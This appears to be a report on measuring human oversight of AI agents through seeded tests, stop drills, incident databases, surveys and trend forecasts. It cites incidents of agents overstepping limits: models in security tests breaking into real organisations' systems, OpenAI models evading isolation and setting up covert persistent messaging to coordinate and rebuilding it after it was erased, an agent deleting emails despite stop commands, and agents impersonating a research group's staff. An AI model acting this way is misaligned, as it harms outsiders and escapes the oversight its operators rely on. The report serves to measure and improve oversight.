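A company can measure its own oversight without waiting for such a trial. The most direct way is a seeded test, in which testers plant known errors among real work and measure the share that reviewers catch. The shop could add 40 false refund requests over a month, some with the wrong amount and some with a photograph of a different lamp, and have the software block payment on them whatever the clerk decides. If the clerk catches 30, the catch rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

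The shop also has to count how many valid refunds the clerk rejects, because a clerk who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The planted errors should be rare and resemble real ones. If they turn up every ten minutes, the clerk will be more alert than on an ordinary day.

The catch rate applies only to decisions that somebody reviews. If a person reviews a random 40% of decisions and catches 75% of the errors among them, they catch 30% of all errors. This overall rate is more informative than either figure alone, but companies rarely have to disclose it.

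Some errors will get past review, so the shop should also measure the time from a faulty action until a person realises something is wrong. This is better reported as the share of all planted errors noticed within an hour, a day and a week. An average over only the noticed errors would make detection look faster than it is, because it leaves out the ones nobody has found.

The time to stop runs from when someone decides to halt the agent until the last resulting action, including actions by subagents and any checks still under way at other companies. The only reliable way to measure this time is a drill in which someone presses the stop button. Suppose the faulty note about lamps causes six wrong refunds an hour, at €40 each. If the clerk takes five hours to notice and another half an hour to stop everything, the shop pays 33 wrong refunds, or €1,320.

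Many companies would probably do badly in such a drill. A VentureBeat survey found that 21% of firms cannot stop runaway agent spending in real time. Spending should be one of the easier things to control, since every model request has a price and software can enforce a limit without understanding what the agent is doing. A firm that can't stop the spending is unlikely to quickly stop an agent that sends customers wrong information. The survey doesn't show that the other 79% can stop their agents, because it only asked firms and did not test them.

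The last measure is the amount of review a company needs to reach a set level of reliability. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding this amount and tries it on 16 agent systems and 750 medical audits. In one type of audit, an agent reads a patient's record, decides whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and gives its confidence. An oversight policy determines which answers the hospital accepts automatically and which go to a clinician. The method picks the policy that requires the least review while reaching the target on one set of cases, then tests it unchanged on a separate set.

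GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, with 72.8% and 72.5% of cases right. But to qualify at 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. In 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews, which would take eight hours at five minutes each.

A simple formula helps explain how this can happen. If the agent alone is right in a share *a* of cases, people review a share *h*, a share *e* of the reviewed cases contain errors, and reviewers correct a share *k* of those errors, the combined reliability is:

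*R* = *a* + *h* × *e* × *k*

This assumes that reviewers never change a correct answer to a wrong one. The two systems have nearly the same *a*, so the gap probably comes from *e*. An agent that is unsure mainly when it is wrong sends reviewers the answers that need correcting. If it is confident when it is wrong, reviewers get correct answers to check instead.

By the same formula, reviewing about 12% of cases would bring either system to 76% accuracy on average if reviewers picked cases at random and corrected every error. The actual requirement is probably much higher in part because Chatrath and colleagues require statistical evidence that the system meets its target on new cases. The 76% target is also modest, since it leaves almost a quarter of the audits wrong.

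A company that uses this method should put its own reviewers' catch rate, *k*, into the calculation. The review needed for a given gain in reliability is inversely proportional to *k*, so if reviewers correct three-quarters of the errors instead of all of them, a requirement to review 29.6% of cases rises to at least 39.5%. Tired reviewers could cancel the whole advantage of the better system. The company should repeat the calculation whenever it changes the agent, the kind of case or the reviewers, and compare the result with the share of cases that people review. If the requirement is 30% and people review 12%, oversight is insufficient even if every approval in the log is genuine.

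## Using incident reports

Incident reports describe real errors, while planted errors show how well a company's reviewers perform on a test. This makes incident reports more persuasive to the public and regulators, but they are much harder to count.

### From an event to a count

A harmful error enters a count of agent incidents only if it happens, someone notices it, someone reports it, and whoever keeps the count classifies it as involving an agent. Leaving classification aside for a moment:

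reported incidents = exposure × true rate × chance of detection × chance of reporting

Exposure is the amount of agent activity, measured in agent-hours or actions, and the true rate is the number of harmful errors per unit of activity. In this invented example, only the agent-hours and the chance of detection change:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 100,000 | 500,000 |
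| Harmful errors per 1,000 agent-hours | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful errors | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share that someone notices | 25% | 10% |
| Share of noticed errors that someone reports | 10% | 10% |
| Reported incidents | 5 | 10 |
| Reported incidents per 100,000 agent-hours | 5 | 2 |

If agents stay equally error-prone while agent-hours grow fivefold, they do five times as much harm. If people also notice a smaller share of that harm, reports might only double, and the reported rate per agent-hour would fall by 60%. A newspaper could describe the doubling as a surge in incidents, and a company could describe the lower rate as a large improvement in safety, but neither figure would reflect a change in the agents' error rate.

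The incident count also depends on the share of agent errors that are classified as agent incidents. If a database editor files half of them under fraud or privacy, a search for agent incidents finds only the other half.

### How removing approval can hide harm

When a company changes its approval settings, the chance of detection will probably change too. Suppose the refund assistant gets 40 of every 10,000 refunds wrong. With per-action approval, the clerk catches 30 of the 40 and the shop pays the other ten. The shop later discovers six of those ten, because the clerk remembers the drafts when the accounts don't add up.

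The shop then turns on auto-approve and makes all 40 wrong payments, four times as many as before. It discovers only four of them, down from six, because the clerk no longer looks at the photographs and customers who receive too much money seldom complain. The 30 errors that the clerk used to catch also disappear from the records, because nobody rejects drafts anymore.

Detection doesn't have to fall. The shop could use the clerk's free time to audit completed refunds, and a good audit might find more errors than a tired clerk did. But the shop would have to set up the audit separately, whereas the approval process already produces a record of rejected drafts.

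Other agents cannot reliably replace the clerk. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems on benchmark tasks. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. The sample leaves out runs in which agents caught a mistake and recovered, so it understates how well agents detect errors. Claude annotated the runs, and the researchers checked only part of its work against human labels.

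### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects "harms or near harms" from AI systems in the real world. Its editors number each incident. Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 covers 101 new incident numbers, the winter roundup 108 and the spring roundup 109. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers 148 for May to July 2026. By mid-November the numbers had reached 1828, an increase of 210 in three and a half months.

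This growth does not measure how often AI causes harm. Atherton warns that clusters in the database partly reflect what the editors were researching. The summer batch includes many cases from Kosovo because reports of manipulated election videos prompted a search through older local news. It also includes events from 2020 and 2021.

Atherton placed only 11 of the 148 incidents in a group for agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. At least three of the 11 involve people using AI to attack or defraud others, rather than an agent exceeding its owner's instructions. The database also has a label for AI agent systems, but the label doesn't show how the owner had configured the system.

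The OECD runs a much larger monitor, which builds its entries automatically from news articles. It listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was dated 16 September 2026, and about 18,935 when its newest visible entry was dated 10 November. The increase over those eight weeks was larger than the entire AI Incident Database.

An entry in the monitor is not always one incident. One entry covers a laboratory simulation in which agents developed their own shorthand. Another, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers more than 300 cases from July in which AI systems reportedly escaped users' control, lied or ignored instructions. The Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, collected these cases and found nearly twice as many as in June. Agent use probably did not double in a month, so either the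 systems behaved worse or people noticed and reported more. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed serious incidents in July.

The OECD tries to correct for growth by dividing incidents by all news events about AI, and *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reports that the resulting rate has been stable. But news coverage is a poor measure of exposure. If journalists wrote twice as many articles about AI companies' share prices, the incident rate would fall even if agents were no safer.

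An incident database may record little about an agent. The OECD's entry for Anthropic's July disclosure, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has fields for the industry, the type of harm, the people affected, the business function and the system's task, but none for memory, delegation or approval. The automatic classifier labelled the task "Event/anomaly detection", although the models were trying to break into computers. An analyst who filtered the database by task would probably miss the case.

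*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a newer catalogue restricted to agents, covers 487 events disclosed since 2022. It labels the agent's causal role in each event, how the event became public, the mechanism and the outcome. The agent acted in 336 of the records that involve generative AI, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. This percentage isn't an estimate of how often agent failures cause harm, because many records are harmless demonstrations of attacks by security researchers. Kumar and colleagues also caution that it reflects what they collected and not the risk of using agents.

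| Source | What it counts | Latest figure | Evidence on the three properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near harms chosen by editors | Numbered up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 | Only what each report happens to mention |
| OECD monitor | Events found in news articles | About 18,935 in November 2026 | No fields for them in the Anthropic entry |
| Kumar and colleagues | Public events involving agents | 487 in September 2026 | No separate labels, though some mechanisms may involve them |
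| Company disclosures | Whatever a company investigates and publishes | No total | Sometimes enough detail to code all three |

Researchers could go back and code existing reports. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that already uses language models to sort AI Incident Database reports into five classifications. Adding three more questions would take little extra work, but no model can extract an approval setting that the original article left out. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, proposes a reporting scheme to get such information into reports from the start. It concludes that many security incidents will remain hard to understand or prevent unless reports cover autonomy, delegation, memory and interactions between agents. It also warns that detailed reports could leak confidential information, which gives companies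 a reason to leave these details out.

### Reporting duties in the EU

Mandatory reports should be more complete than news coverage, but the EU's main reporting requirement can't yet provide a time series. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The rules for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 at the earliest, so there will probably be few such reports before then. Article 55 already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

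The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Thirty wrong refunds of €40, or an error that a clerk caught in time, would be unlikely to qualify. The definition doesn't depend on whether the system had memory, delegated work or acted without approval. An investigation might uncover these facts, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the EU had not yet explained how companies should analyse root causes or what information they should use.

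The first test of these powers concerns two incidents disclosed in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic said that their agents had reached other organisations' systems during testing. According to Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and requested more information in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

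Future counts will depend partly on whether the Act, which exempts research, covers incidents in testing. Lawyers dispute this, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, reports of such incidents will continue to depend on companies' willingness to disclose them. If it doesn't, the number of reports could rise even if agents escape from tests no more often than before.

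### Four cases coded for the three properties

Published accounts of four incidents from 2025 and 2026 vary widely in how much evidence they give about memory, delegation and approval. In the table, "strict" and "loose" refer to the tests for the joint share.

| Case | Setting | Memory | Delegation | No per-action approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Misuse of a deployed product | Loose | Loose | Loose |
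| OpenClaw and a user's emails, February 2026 | Ordinary deployment | Unknown | Unknown | Loose at least |
| Anthropic's security tests, April–July 2026 | Test | None described | None described | Strict |
| OpenAI's security tests, May–July 2026 | Test | Strict | Strict | Strict |

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code for espionage. By the company's account, the attackers' system saved information between sessions so it could resume its work, and divided the work among subagents. People made a handful of major decisions in each campaign, so the system took some actions without approval but did not meet the strict test. The attackers wanted the system to work this way, so the case is evidence of misuse, not of an agent escaping its owner's supervision.

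The OpenClaw case is closer to the concern behind the joint share. According to its entry in the AI Incident Database, an agent built with OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite commands to stop. An action that continues against the user's instructions is unapproved. But the entry's summary doesn't establish whether the agent had used its own notes or another agent was involved.

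Many accounts of ordinary deployments give this little detail. *Enterprise AI Agents Expand Despite Security Risks* (Mills, 2026) describes an April incident in which a coding agent took nine seconds to delete a company's whole production database and all its backups. Nobody could have reviewed several steps in that time, but a person might have approved a single command that did all the damage. Without a log, we can't tell whether anyone approved the deletion.

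The two test cases are much better documented because the companies had complete records and published long explanations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models searching for hidden information in simulated networks. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In six test runs, models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. One model stopped when it realised its target was real, and another continued. Nobody was approving the actions, and the account doesn't mention memory between runs or work passed between agents. Missing approval was enough to cause harm without the other two properties.

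OpenAI's case passes all three strict tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models that were supposed to work separately found a way around their isolation and left each other notes that persisted between runs. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and asked one another for help. Without any person directing them to, they gained access to OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

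This case also exposes a weakness in any measure based on settings. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of the environments where it emerged, so an inspector who read the configuration would have recorded no memory or delegation, even though both would have appeared in logs of what the agents did.

Neither test belongs in the joint share, which excludes tests. Both companies had also turned off safeguards that protect their public products, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often deployed agents break into other systems. The law firm Lowenstein writes that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". A test can still harm outsiders. During a safety-testing firm's evaluation in late October, agents tried to attack the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. A useful incident record would therefore state separately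 whether the agent was in a test or in ordinary use, and whether its actions reached outsiders.

### EMA's survey of out-of-scope actions

Companies publish few incidents, so another approach is to ask them in confidence. Enterprise Management Associates, a research and consulting firm, surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. TechInformed reports that 65% had seen an AI agent act outside its "intended scope or authorized access". Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents, commissioned the research.

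The 65% combines the 29% of organisations where the action had a measurable impact, such as exposed data or financial loss, and the 36% where someone caught it before it did material damage. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* instead gives the 29% as a share of the affected companies, which would make it 19% of the sample. That must be a mistake, because the unrounded figures of 29.2% and 35.6% add up to about 65%.

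For a random sample, the margin of error would be between six and seven points. The wording of the question adds more uncertainty than that. "Intended scope" could cover an agent that opened the wrong folder as well as one that deleted a customer's account, and EMA doesn't separate the impacts by type or severity. The survey also counts organisations rather than incidents, so it treats a company with one incident in a million actions the same as a company with one every hour. As companies run more agents for longer, almost every company will eventually see at least one such action, even if agents become more reliable.

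The sample includes organisations that were still evaluating agents, so some of the incidents may have happened in trials. About 91% of respondents worked in technology roles, and 71% worked for organisations headquartered in North America. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, asked a different question and found that only 8% of respondents thought agents never exceeded their intended permissions. The difference in wording could easily explain the gap between the two surveys.

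About a third of EMA's respondents knew of no out-of-scope action, but many of them may not have noticed one if it happened. About 47% of the organisations had no automated central list of their agents, and 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that seven organisations usually first learned of out-of-scope actions from a customer or partner. These answers are more useful than the 65% figure because they concern the chance of detection, which incident counts leave out.

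The survey provides little evidence about the joint share. About 34% of organisations checked an agent's authorisation when it attempted a specific action, but software can make that check without involving a person.

### What a clean record can rule out

A company's claim that its agents have never caused an incident is more reassuring the more actions those agents have taken.

If each action has a probability *p* of causing an incident and the actions are independent, the probability of no incidents in *n* actions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

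(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 actions without an incident, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. That may be acceptable for a shop that handles 500 refunds a day, since it would mean at most about one incident a week. At a million actions a day, the same rate would mean 300 daily incidents. The roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's busiest internal platform would take a million actions in little more than an hour if each took 30 an hour. To rule out more than one incident a day at a million actions a day, a company would need about three million actions without an incident.

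The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed every incident. If people notice only a share *d* of them, the limit becomes 3 / (*nd*). With a 25% chance of detection, the rate could be as high as 12 in 10,000 even after 10,000 actions with no noticed incidents. At a million actions a day, that is 1,200 incidents a day. The calculation also treats actions as independent, which is optimistic, especially for agents with memory. If one faulty note affects 50 refunds in a row, 10,000 refunds are closer to 200 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 1.5% of these 50-refund runs, even with full detection.

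Anthropic's security tests are a real example of how having no known incidents can be misleading. Before 23 July 2026, the company knew of no case in which a model had reached an outside organisation's systems, because nobody had searched the records for one. It then reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the rule of three, zero incidents in that many runs would have implied a rate of at most about 2 in 100,000. The review found six affected runs, or about 4 in 100,000.

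Those six runs are also a rare example of an incident count with a known denominator. The rate is still uncertain because four of the six involved the same scenario and organisation, so they weren't independent. Even so, repeating the search on later tests would give a much better trend than any of the public databases.

### When incidents lag and near misses lead

Incident reports usually lag behind the joint share, because a deployer has to stop requiring approval before an unapproved action can go wrong. Detection and publication add more delay. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but the company found it in late July and disclosed it on 30 July. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had noticed nothing. The OpenClaw case happened in February and entered the AI Incident Database in May at the earliest. A rise in database entries can therefore reflect deployments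 from several months earlier.

One disclosure can also prompt others. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had published an incident. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported a small number of further cases in which models had used exposed login details on other services. A cluster of reports in one month may therefore reflect more searching rather than more incidents.

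Incidents could also precede a fall in the joint share, if they frighten companies into restoring control. Mills reports that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab began blocking unauthorised outside agents from customer accounts in October 2026, though the banks cited regulation and liability rather than a particular incident.

Near misses are a better candidate for an early warning of harm. They are more common than serious incidents, and a company can count them before anyone outside is hurt. For the count to be useful, the company must keep the definition fixed, divide by the number of actions, and use a detection method that still works when approval settings change. A count of drafts the clerk rejects fails this last condition because it drops to zero when the shop turns on auto-approve. A count of payments the software blocks for exceeding the order's value would meet it. If blocked payments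 rise from 2 to 6 per 10,000 attempts under the same rule, the assistant is probably making more errors of other kinds too, including some the rule can't catch.

A report of a near miss also has to reach someone who can act on it. In late May, about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message system and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. But the people who led the response to a related security problem in early July didn't know about the message system or understand its significance. They rebuilt the affected software, which erased the agents' messages. Testing resumed, and within days the agents had set up a new message system.

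## Combining the indicators into a forecast with warning thresholds

A forecast of the joint share has to use indicators that each cover part of it. Indicators that change early are the most useful, but analysts often call something a leading indicator based on one good example.

### Testing whether an indicator leads

On 5 December 2024, a developer published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar on GitHub. Anthropic added a calendar tool to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August. The unofficial server preceded these tools by about four and eight months, respectively. Stein cites the case to support the idea that public tools can foreshadow wider use.

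This is only one case, and Stein chose it after both companies had acted. Developers had published almost 4,900 tools by January 2025, and Stein doesn't report how many of them later reached a major chatbot. Google Calendar is also so popular that anyone could have guessed chatbots would soon connect to it. Stein's study came out in 2026, too late to warn anyone.

In another of Stein's examples, a server for a wallet from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase appeared on GitHub in January 2025, three months before an official version in April. The outcome here is the release of an official server, whereas in the calendar example it is a chatbot adding a tool. An analyst who can choose the outcome after the fact will nearly always find a lead.

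Stein also compares four ways of monitoring agents:

| Method | Early warning | Coverage | High-stakes uses | Cost and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting public tools | Yes | Fairly wide, but can't identify groups of users | Public tools only | Cheap and easy to automate |
| Scraping news, job adverts and company websites | Yes | Fairly wide, sometimes lacking detail | Public announcements only | Moderate |
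| Interviews and surveys of regulated companies | No, months or a year late | Precise, but limited to selected firms | Good if answers are mandatory | Expensive |
| Usage data from providers | Partly, once people use the agent | Wide and precise | Partial, since providers may not see the riskiest uses | Cheap if the provider grants access |

These ratings are Stein's judgement, illustrated with examples such as the Coinbase wallet. They suggest a sensible order of work, in which cheap methods find something new and expensive ones establish how much of it there is. To find out whether tool counts really give early warning, an analyst would need to:

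1. Fix the outcome. For example, one of the three most popular chatbots adds a built-in tool for a service.
2. Publish the alarm rule and the time limit in advance. For example, an alarm goes off when a service's MCP server passes 10,000 monthly downloads, and the outcome must follow within a year.
3. Apply the rule to every service, and measure each lead from the day the data became available.
4. Count the false alarms and the outcomes that came without an alarm.

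Suppose the analyst tracks 500 services and the rule sets off alarms for 40 of them. Within a year, chatbots add 12 of those 40, plus three services that set off no alarm. The rule has caught 12 of 15 additions, but 28 of its 40 alarms were false. The alarms are still informative, because 30% of the services with an alarm were added, compared with 3% of all services. The analyst should then try a simpler rule, such as picking the 40 services with the most users. If that also catches 12, counting tools hasn't improved the forecast, except perhaps by giving earlier warning.

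Testing an indicator against the joint share itself is harder because there is only one series to predict. If two measures both rise steadily, shifting one by a few months can make either seem to lead the other. It is better to check, across many companies, whether those with an unusually large rise in payment tools later have an unusually large rise in unapproved payments.

Publication delays also shorten an indicator's lead time. If an indicator changes four months before the outcome it predicts, but its publisher releases quarterly figures a month after each quarter ends, a change at the start of a quarter becomes public only when the outcome arrives.

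### Extending a trend

Suppose the joint share rises from 20% to 40% in a year. The date at which it reaches 60% depends on the assumed shape of the growth:

| Growth | What stays constant | After 6 more months | After 12 more months | Reaches 60% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | The share doubles every year | 57% | 80% | 7 months |
| Logistic | The odds multiply by 2.67 every year | 52% | 64% | 10 months |
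| Linear | The share gains 20 points every year | 50% | 60% | 12 months |

The odds are the autonomous share divided by the remaining share. They are 0.25 at 20%, 0.67 at 40% and 1.5 at 60%. Logistic growth is fast in the middle and slows as the share nears a ceiling, here 100%. Exponential growth has no ceiling and would take the share past 100% after another 16 months, so it can't continue for long.

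All three curves pass exactly through 20% and 40%, so those two readings can't show which is right. A third reading six months later would help only if it were very precise. Telling 52% from 50% takes a random sample of about 2,200 deployments, even if the first two readings were exact.

Sampling error in the readings can matter more than the choice of curve. If each reading came from 200 deployments, the 20-point rise would have a margin of error of nearly nine points. Even if the growth were known to be linear and the latest reading were exactly 40%, the share could reach 60% after anywhere from 8 to 21 months.

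A longer series doesn't always show whether growth is about to level off. Stein fitted a curve to 16 months of data on the share of downloads going to general-purpose tools. The fitted curve leveled off at 55%, with a confidence interval from 50% to 100%. The share had already reached 50%, so growth could have been almost over or continued until general-purpose tools made up all downloads.

The choice of curve matters most when a share is small. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers pull requests, or proposed code changes, in a million important open-source projects. The share with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Projecting from those two figures, the share would reach 50% in December 2026 under exponential growth, February 2027 under logistic growth and April 2029 under linear growth.

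A logistic curve is a reasonable default for a share, but its ceiling may be well below 100%, because companies may keep requiring approval for some kinds of work indefinitely. With a ceiling of 50%, the share in the first example would never reach 60%.

### Why a share can fall

None of these curves allows for a decline, but in VentureBeat's surveys the share of organisations that allowed or planned unreviewed changes fell within a month. In *Fully autonomous AI hits reality*, Sandle (2026) expects tighter controls and selective automation to define the next phase of AI more than complete autonomy. A forecast should therefore give some probability to a decline.

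A share can also grow slowly, or fall, while the number of autonomous agents grows quickly. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports GitHub's own figures for pull requests that began with an agent's draft. These pull requests rose from 17% of the total in March to over 40% in September, and their number grew about sixfold to 110 million. Other pull requests must have grown by up to 85% in that time. If they had stayed at their March level, the agents' share would have reached about 55%.

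Some falls in an indicator come from how it was measured. Amplifying, a research group that tracks coding agents, looks for marks that agents leave on public pull requests. It found them on 21% of a sample of 600 in late August (Amplifying, 2026) and on 32.5% in late September (Amplifying's *Agent Trends*). *State of the Coding Agent Market* (Amplifying, 2026), which covers data up to 1 December, reports 17.8% of 1,990. Yet the six main agents produced slightly more marked pull requests a week in late November than in late October. The latest sample came from two short windows, one of them on the Sunday of Thanksgiving weekend, so timing may explain part of the fall.

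An alarm that a single reading can set off would often be false, because signals can also break. Amplifying counted about 27,000 pull requests a week from Jules, Google's coding agent, in late October and only nine in late November. Either Google changed how Jules marks its work or people suddenly stopped using it. The December text still calls Jules "the quiet riser", apparently because only the numbers update automatically. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* warns that some of its large counts can swing by 30% to 40% between runs.

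### How past forecasts have done

The easiest forecast about agents to check is about code. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) estimated in February 2026 that Claude Code was writing 4% of public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes to code). It forecast that Claude Code would write more than 20% of all daily commits by the end of the year if the trend continued. For that to happen, the share would have to double about every five months.

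The forecast has a date, a number and a starting point, but its result depends on what gets counted. The starting figure covers public commits, while the forecast covers "all daily commits", which could include private ones. Amplifying found Claude Code's mark on 17.5% of public pull requests created on 30 November. That is close to 20%, but one pull request can contain many commits. For this reason, Lee (2026), in *가트너 2027 기술 트렌드 10개, 넷은 AI 에이전트 관리 기술*, declined to score a similar forecast about commits against a count of pull requests.

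Estimates of agents' share of software work vary widely:

| Source | What was counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) | Commits to 5,682 projects that much other software depends on | July 2026 | 5.3% |
| AI World | Pull requests in a million important open-source projects | May 2026 | 10% |
| *Agentic Much?* (2026) | GitHub projects with signs of agent use | Published January 2026 | 16–23% |
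| Amplifying | Public pull requests in 32 programming languages | October 2026 | 30% |
| EconoTimes, from GitHub | Pull requests begun by an agent | September 2026 | Over 40% |

A forecast that agents would do 20% of software work by autumn 2026 could look far too high or far too low, depending on which row of the table it is compared with. The detection method also affects the result. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* looked for four kinds of signal and found declared AI involvement in 4.13% of commits during the first half of 2026. An analysis of 15 large projects by the research firm RedMonk looked for only two kinds and found under 1% for the same months.

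Forecasts from research and consulting firms are usually harder to score. The table includes forecasts from Gartner (2025), Forrester's *Predictions 2026* and Deloitte, which also quotes two Gartner forecasts.

| Forecast | Due | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner: most business applications will have built-in AI assistants | End of 2025 | Due, but impossible to score |
| Gartner: 40% of business applications will include agents for specific tasks | End of 2026 | Almost due, with two versions of the target |
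| O'Laughlin and colleagues: Claude Code will write over 20% of daily commits | End of 2026 | Almost due, and possible to score once someone counts commits |
| Forrester: half the vendors of business management software will launch "autonomous governance modules" | 2026 | Almost due, but needs a list of vendors and a test for such a module |
| Deloitte: the most advanced businesses will "begin to lay the foundation" for having people monitor agents instead of approving their work | 2026 | Can hardly fail |
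| Gartner: a third of agent systems will combine agents with different skills | 2027 | Not due |
| Gartner: companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects | End of 2027 | Not due |
| Gartner: agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions | 2028 | Not due, and needs a definition of a decision |

Only the first of these predictions has reached its deadline. IT-Online published the original wording, which was that "almost every enterprise application" would have an assistant by the end of 2025. Gartner revised the release ten days after publishing it, and the new version uses "most" in one place and "the vast majority" in another. These are three different targets, and the release doesn't specify a count that could show whether any of them was met.

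The 40% forecast has a similar problem. Gartner's headline gives 40%, but the body of the release gives "up to 40%", which would be true even if the share had stayed at 5%. The forecast also fits poorly with one Gartner made six months earlier, that 33% of business applications would include agentic AI by 2028. Either Gartner became much more optimistic in half a year or it defined agents differently in the two forecasts.

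Gartner's forecast about systems that combine several agents is the most relevant to delegation. It could be read as having already come true, since KPMG's survey for the second quarter of 2026 found that 18% of large US companies were orchestrating several agents, about a third of the 53% that were deploying agents. But KPMG counted companies, while Gartner's forecast concerns systems. Definitions haven't improved since, as Gartner (2026) predicts more than 10 billion autonomous agents by the end of 2030 without defining the term.

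Forecasting platforms require people to state how a question will be decided, but few of their questions concern approval. *Autonomous AI-Led Training Runs at Frontier Labs by 2028* comes close, asking whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind will announce that an agent has started and managed a large training run by itself. The page gives the minimum cost as $1 million in one place and $10 million in another. The question would also resolve as "no" if a company did this without announcing it. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* mostly covers benchmarks and company news, and its author's opinion decides whether computer use has "significantly improved".

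Some forecasts can't be settled because nobody releases the figure they depend on. State of AI Report's *agentic commerce* includes a forecast about purchases completed by agents, to be graded in October 2026. When the forecast was made, no major retailer published those sales separately. Salesforce estimated that AI and agents influenced 20% of online holiday sales in 2025, but that estimate can't settle the forecast because an agent can influence a purchase that a person completes.

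A usable forecast of the joint share would give a probability, a date, a definition and a data source. In the example of a share that has reached 40%, an analyst might give exponential growth a 20% chance, logistic growth 50%, and linear growth, slower growth or a fall the remaining 30%. Only the first two take the share above 60% within a year, so the analyst forecasts a 70% chance that it will exceed 60% by then. A common way to score this forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. The analyst scores 0.09 if the share exceeds 60% and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

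### The combined table

Amplifying also offers a rare outside measure of review. In a sample of 268 merged agent pull requests from August, from projects run by organisations or with at least ten stars, 56% had no human reviewer other than the author. The margin of error is six points, assuming a random sample. The author may have read the code, so the 56% figure doesn't measure how often approval was missing. It also depends on which agents people use. Nearly all the work by GitHub's Copilot agent had a reviewer, while most of the work by the coding agents Codex and Devin did not.

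The table compares this measure with the other main indicators. It lists each indicator's lead over a rise in the joint share, and all of these leads still need the kind of test described above.

| Indicator | Property measured | Unit | Likely lead | Main bias | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of action tools | What agents could do | Downloads | Months | Experiments and automatic reinstalls | Monthly, if someone repeats the study |
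| Public agent cards | Readiness to accept delegated tasks | Cards | Months | Misses private agents | One scan so far |
| Plans to stop human review | Future approval settings | Organisations | Up to a year | Volunteers and sponsors | Irregular |
| Time agents spend waiting for people | Pressure to remove approval | Session hours | Possibly months | One unusual company | One study |
| Agent-started pull requests | Amount of agent work | Pull requests | Unclear | Software only, and signals break | Daily to yearly |
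| Auto-approve rate | Missing approval | Sessions | None, as it is a component | One product and a changing mix of users | One study |
| Use of subagents | Delegation, loose test | Users | None, as it is a component | Heavy users | One day |
| Merged agent code without a reviewer | Later review | Pull requests | Unclear | Small sample and mix of agents | Irregular |
| Inspected random sample of deployments | Joint share | Deployments | None, as it is the target | Refusals | Doesn't exist yet; quarterly would be enough |
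| Incident reports | Harm | Incidents | Negative | Attention and detection | Continuous |

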